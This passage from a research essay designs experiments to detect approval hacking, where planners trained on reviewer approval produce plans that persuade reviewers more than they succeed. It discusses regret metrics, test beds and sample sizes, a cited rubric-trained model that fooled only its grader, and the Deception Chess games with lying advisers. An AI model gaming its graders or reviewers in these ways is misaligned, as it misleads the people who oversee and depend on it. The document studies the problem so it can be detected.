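*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, called selection regret, for models that choose among machine-learning experiments. Giving a model lessons from experiments in three other settings cut its selection regret by 78% compared with giving it none.

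Regret grows with the number of plans on the menu, even when reviewers' errors are random. If those errors vary as much as the plans' quality does, average regret is about 0.17 standard deviations with two plans, 0.45 with ten and 0.66 with fifty. The chosen plan gets better as the menu grows, but the best available plan improves faster. Comparing planners by regret is therefore misleading unless their menus are the same size.

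The measured gap between the best plan and the chosen one also depends on luck. Suppose ten plans each have a 50% chance of success and the executor tries each once. At least one will almost certainly succeed, while the chosen plan will succeed only half the time, so the reviewer's choice will seem much worse than the best one even though all ten plans are equally good. The executor should try each plan several times so that the researchers can use some attempts to identify the best plan and the others to score it.

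Even without luck, regret can fail to show the damage from training. If an approval-trained planner never includes a recovery test in its database migrations, every plan on the menu will be equally bad and regret will be zero. So the researchers should also compare the chosen plan with the best plan that any of the planners wrote for the same task.

### Telling approval hacking from other patterns

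The table compares a planner trained on approval with the untrained one, using fresh reviewers who rate plans one at a time.

| Approval | Success | False positive rate | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Level or lower | Rises | Approval hacking |
| Level | Level | High, but unchanged | Noise: reviewers make the same mistakes as before |
| Rises | Level | Unchanged | Neither: the planner presents its good plans better |
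| Rises | Rises as much | Level or lower | Neither: the plans have improved |
| Rises | Rises as much | Rises | Mixed: better plans, but more convincing failures |
| Level, while the training reward rises | Level | Level | Neither: the planner exploits only the reward model |

Researchers can easily mistake the last pattern for approval hacking if they measure approval with the grader they used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to satisfy lists of criteria. Judges who used the list preferred its answers to the original model's, but similar judges without the list preferred the original model's. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about 1.1 points for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness and almost 0.9 for factual correctness. If people reacted like the second set of judges, they would reject the trained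 model's answers, and the model would have fooled only its grader.

If the false positive rate rises as much for the outcome-trained planner as for the approval-trained one, the cause is probably something common to both, such as greater fluency.

When reviewers choose from a menu of plans, the optimizer's curse will make the chosen plans look better than they are, whichever planner wrote them. If menus are the same size, approval hacking shows up as a wider gap between expected and actual results for the approval-trained planner than for the untrained one.

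### Where to run the experiment

Multi-step questions are the easiest place to begin. In Planorama, Balepur and colleagues gave users course credit or a dollar per question, and each attempt took at most three minutes. Users answered more accurately with a plan than without one, so the plans affected the results. The correct answers are known for certain, but it takes many attempts to learn which of two plans helps more. The plans also averaged only three steps and the questions had nothing at stake, so this test is very different from choosing a plan for a database migration.

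Almost perfect ground truth is easy to get in games with strong engines. A chess engine can assess positions far better than any human reviewer, and can assess thousands in an afternoon. A planner could propose a strategy for the next ten moves, and a fixed program of moderate strength could try to follow it. But chess leaves out much of what makes real plans hard to judge, because all the information is on the board and the rules never change.

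A simulated business is more realistic. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested AI agents on simulated retail tasks with verifiable outcomes. Agents with a real plan succeeded 7.2 percentage points more often than agents with a shuffled, sham plan (90% confidence interval 1.2 to 13.4 points). Every test bed should include a sham plan to check that plans affect outcomes, because if they don't, it doesn't matter which plan a reviewer chooses. The difference between two sensible plans may well be smaller than the 7 points between a real plan and a sham one.

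A simulated business could include the migration. The executor would move a small database following each plan, and a script would then destroy the live copy and try to restore it. But the ground truth would be only as accurate as the simulation, which someone would have to build.

Machine-learning experiments run by agents have real results that nobody knows beforehand, and researchers already review proposals for them. Kanke allowed the executor at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor per experiment. Larger experiments use far more computing time. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* uses more than 2,600 records that took over 171,000 processor-hours, or about 66 processor-hours each.

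Some of the necessary results already exist. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* provides 288 ideas with measured outcomes, and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* provides 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards. Before training anything, researchers could use these to measure how well reviewers judge ideas and which cues sway their choices. The main test needs new results, because an approval-trained planner will write plans that nobody has carried out.

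| Test bed | Realism | Cost | Quality of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | Low: short plans, nothing at stake | Low: about a dollar and three minutes per attempt | High for answers, rougher for plans |
| Games with strong engines | Low: fixed rules, everything visible | Very low | Very high |
| Simulated businesses | Medium to high | High to build, then low | Only as good as the simulation |
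| Machine-learning experiments | High for research, uncertain elsewhere | Medium to high | High for small experiments, less certain at larger scale |

It is probably best to work out the procedure on multi-step questions first, then run the main test on machine-learning experiments. Chess is attractive for menus of fifty plans, because executing that many would take a lot of computing time anywhere else. A hundred tasks with fifty plans from each of three planners come to 15,000 executions. At 45 minutes each, these would take up to 11,250 processor-hours.

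### Two games of Deception Chess

In late 2023, members of LessWrong ran a small test of whether people can use advice they can't fully trust, using a game they called Deception Chess. A weak player faced a computer opponent with help from three stronger players, who discussed each move in a group chat. One adviser wanted the player to win, and the other two secretly wanted a loss. The player didn't know which adviser was trying to help.

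The organiser completed only two games. In the first, a moderately weak amateur beat a somewhat stronger opponent, with help from advisers who were stronger still. The dishonest advisers had recommended mostly good moves for the first half of the game to gain the amateur's trust, and one of them talked him out of a mistake the honest adviser had proposed. He also turned down a winning move from the honest adviser because it gave up a pawn's protection and looked suspicious.

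In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were much better. With time running out, a dishonest adviser suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser called this a terrible blunder, but the player captured the rook anyway and was soon checkmated. He also struggled with chess notation and believed that only one adviser was lying.

Two games can't establish how often deception works, but they show why winning or losing is a poor measure of a player's judgement. After the first game, the winner thought one of the dishonest advisers was 70% likely to be the honest one. After the second, the loser said he had been sure that the adviser who suggested the capture was lying, and he correctly named the other liar once he learned there were two.

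A commenter suggested replacing whole games with single positions in which strong players agree on the best move and weak players don't. This would give a clearer result in a few minutes, and the player couldn't work out whom to trust by watching earlier advice succeed or fail. A test of plan selection designed this way could include hundreds of separate choices in the time the two games took to organise and play.

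### How many plans the test needs

Suppose reviewers approve 45% of the untrained planner's failing plans, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60%. That is slightly less than the increases Wen and colleagues found, which ranged from 18 to 24 points. The usual approximation for comparing two proportions is

*n* = (1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

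where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p* is their average. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With 45% and 60%, the answer is 173 failing plans from each planner.

Only failing plans count, so each planner has to supply about 346 plans if half of them fail, or 865 if only a fifth fail. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 45% to 50%, would take almost 1,600 failing plans from each planner.

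These figures assume that every verdict is independent, as it would be if each reviewer judged one plan on a task of its own. In practice, each reviewer judges several, and a lenient reviewer will be lenient about all of them. If each reviewer judges *k* failing plans from one planner, and two verdicts by the same person have a correlation of *r*, the number of failing plans has to grow by a factor of

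1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*

With ten failing plans per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, which raises the requirement from 173 to 251. Having each reviewer judge plans from both planners can avoid most of this increase, because a reviewer's general leniency then affects both planners equally. But reviewers who receive feedback should see only one planner, so the larger number applies to them.

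Plans for the same task also resemble one another. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* made 265 matched comparisons but used only 23 tasks, which helps explain its wide confidence interval. Adding tasks usually narrows the interval more than adding plans per task.

If training raises the false positive rate by 15 points more with late feedback than with immediate feedback, the researchers would need about four times as many plans in total to detect that difference as to detect a simple 15-point rise. This is a good reason to run the main comparison first and add the other conditions only if it shows an effect.

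The main comparison is feasible in most of the test beds. At three minutes per verdict, judging 692 plans takes about 35 hours, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' human study. Running 692 small machine-learning experiments would take at most about 520 processor-hours. Hiring people to carry out the plans would be expensive. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for projects that took 103 hours on average, or about $2,660 each. At that rate, 692 projects would cost more than $1.8 million, not including computing or reviews.

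### What could make the result misleading

Telling a planner to mislead reviewers, as Deception Chess did with its advisers, mainly tests the reviewers. It would be much quicker than training a planner on approval, but it can't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. The resulting plans may also differ in kind, because a dishonest chess adviser knows which move is bad, while an approval-trained planner may not know its plan's flaws. This could be why Wen and colleagues' probe did so poorly on flaws that arose in training.

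Planted flaws are still useful for calibration. The researchers could remove an important step from some good plans and check how often reviewers notice. If reviewers never notice, the task is too hard to reveal any change caused by training.

An executor that repairs bad plans can hide the effect. Suppose plans with a recovery test succeed 90% of the time, and plans without one succeed 50% of the time if the executor follows them literally. If the executor instead repairs 60% of the failures among the plans without a test, their success rate rises to 80%. The difference shrinks from 40 points to 10, and the researchers need about 200 plans of each kind to detect it instead of 20.

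Forbidding executors to repair plans would be unrealistic, because capable executors do this in ordinary work. One compromise is to allow changes only to experimental details, as in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. With automated executors, researchers could carry out each plan twice, once literally and once with freedom to improve it. The result of the literal run would measure the plan's own quality, and the difference between the two results would measure how much the executor contributed.

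The study's reliance on short tasks is its hardest limitation to remove. Reviewers may judge long plans differently. Results from small experiments also may not hold at larger scale, a limitation Si, Yang and their co-authors acknowledge in their automated experiments. The researchers could include tasks of several lengths and check whether the false positive rate rises more on the longer tasks.

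The effects of a real delay are also hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Researchers can withhold a result for a week, but it will still show reviewers clearly whether the plan worked. A simulated business could add some of the confusion of a real delay by including failures unrelated to the plan, so that reviewers who learn that data was lost would still have to work out why.
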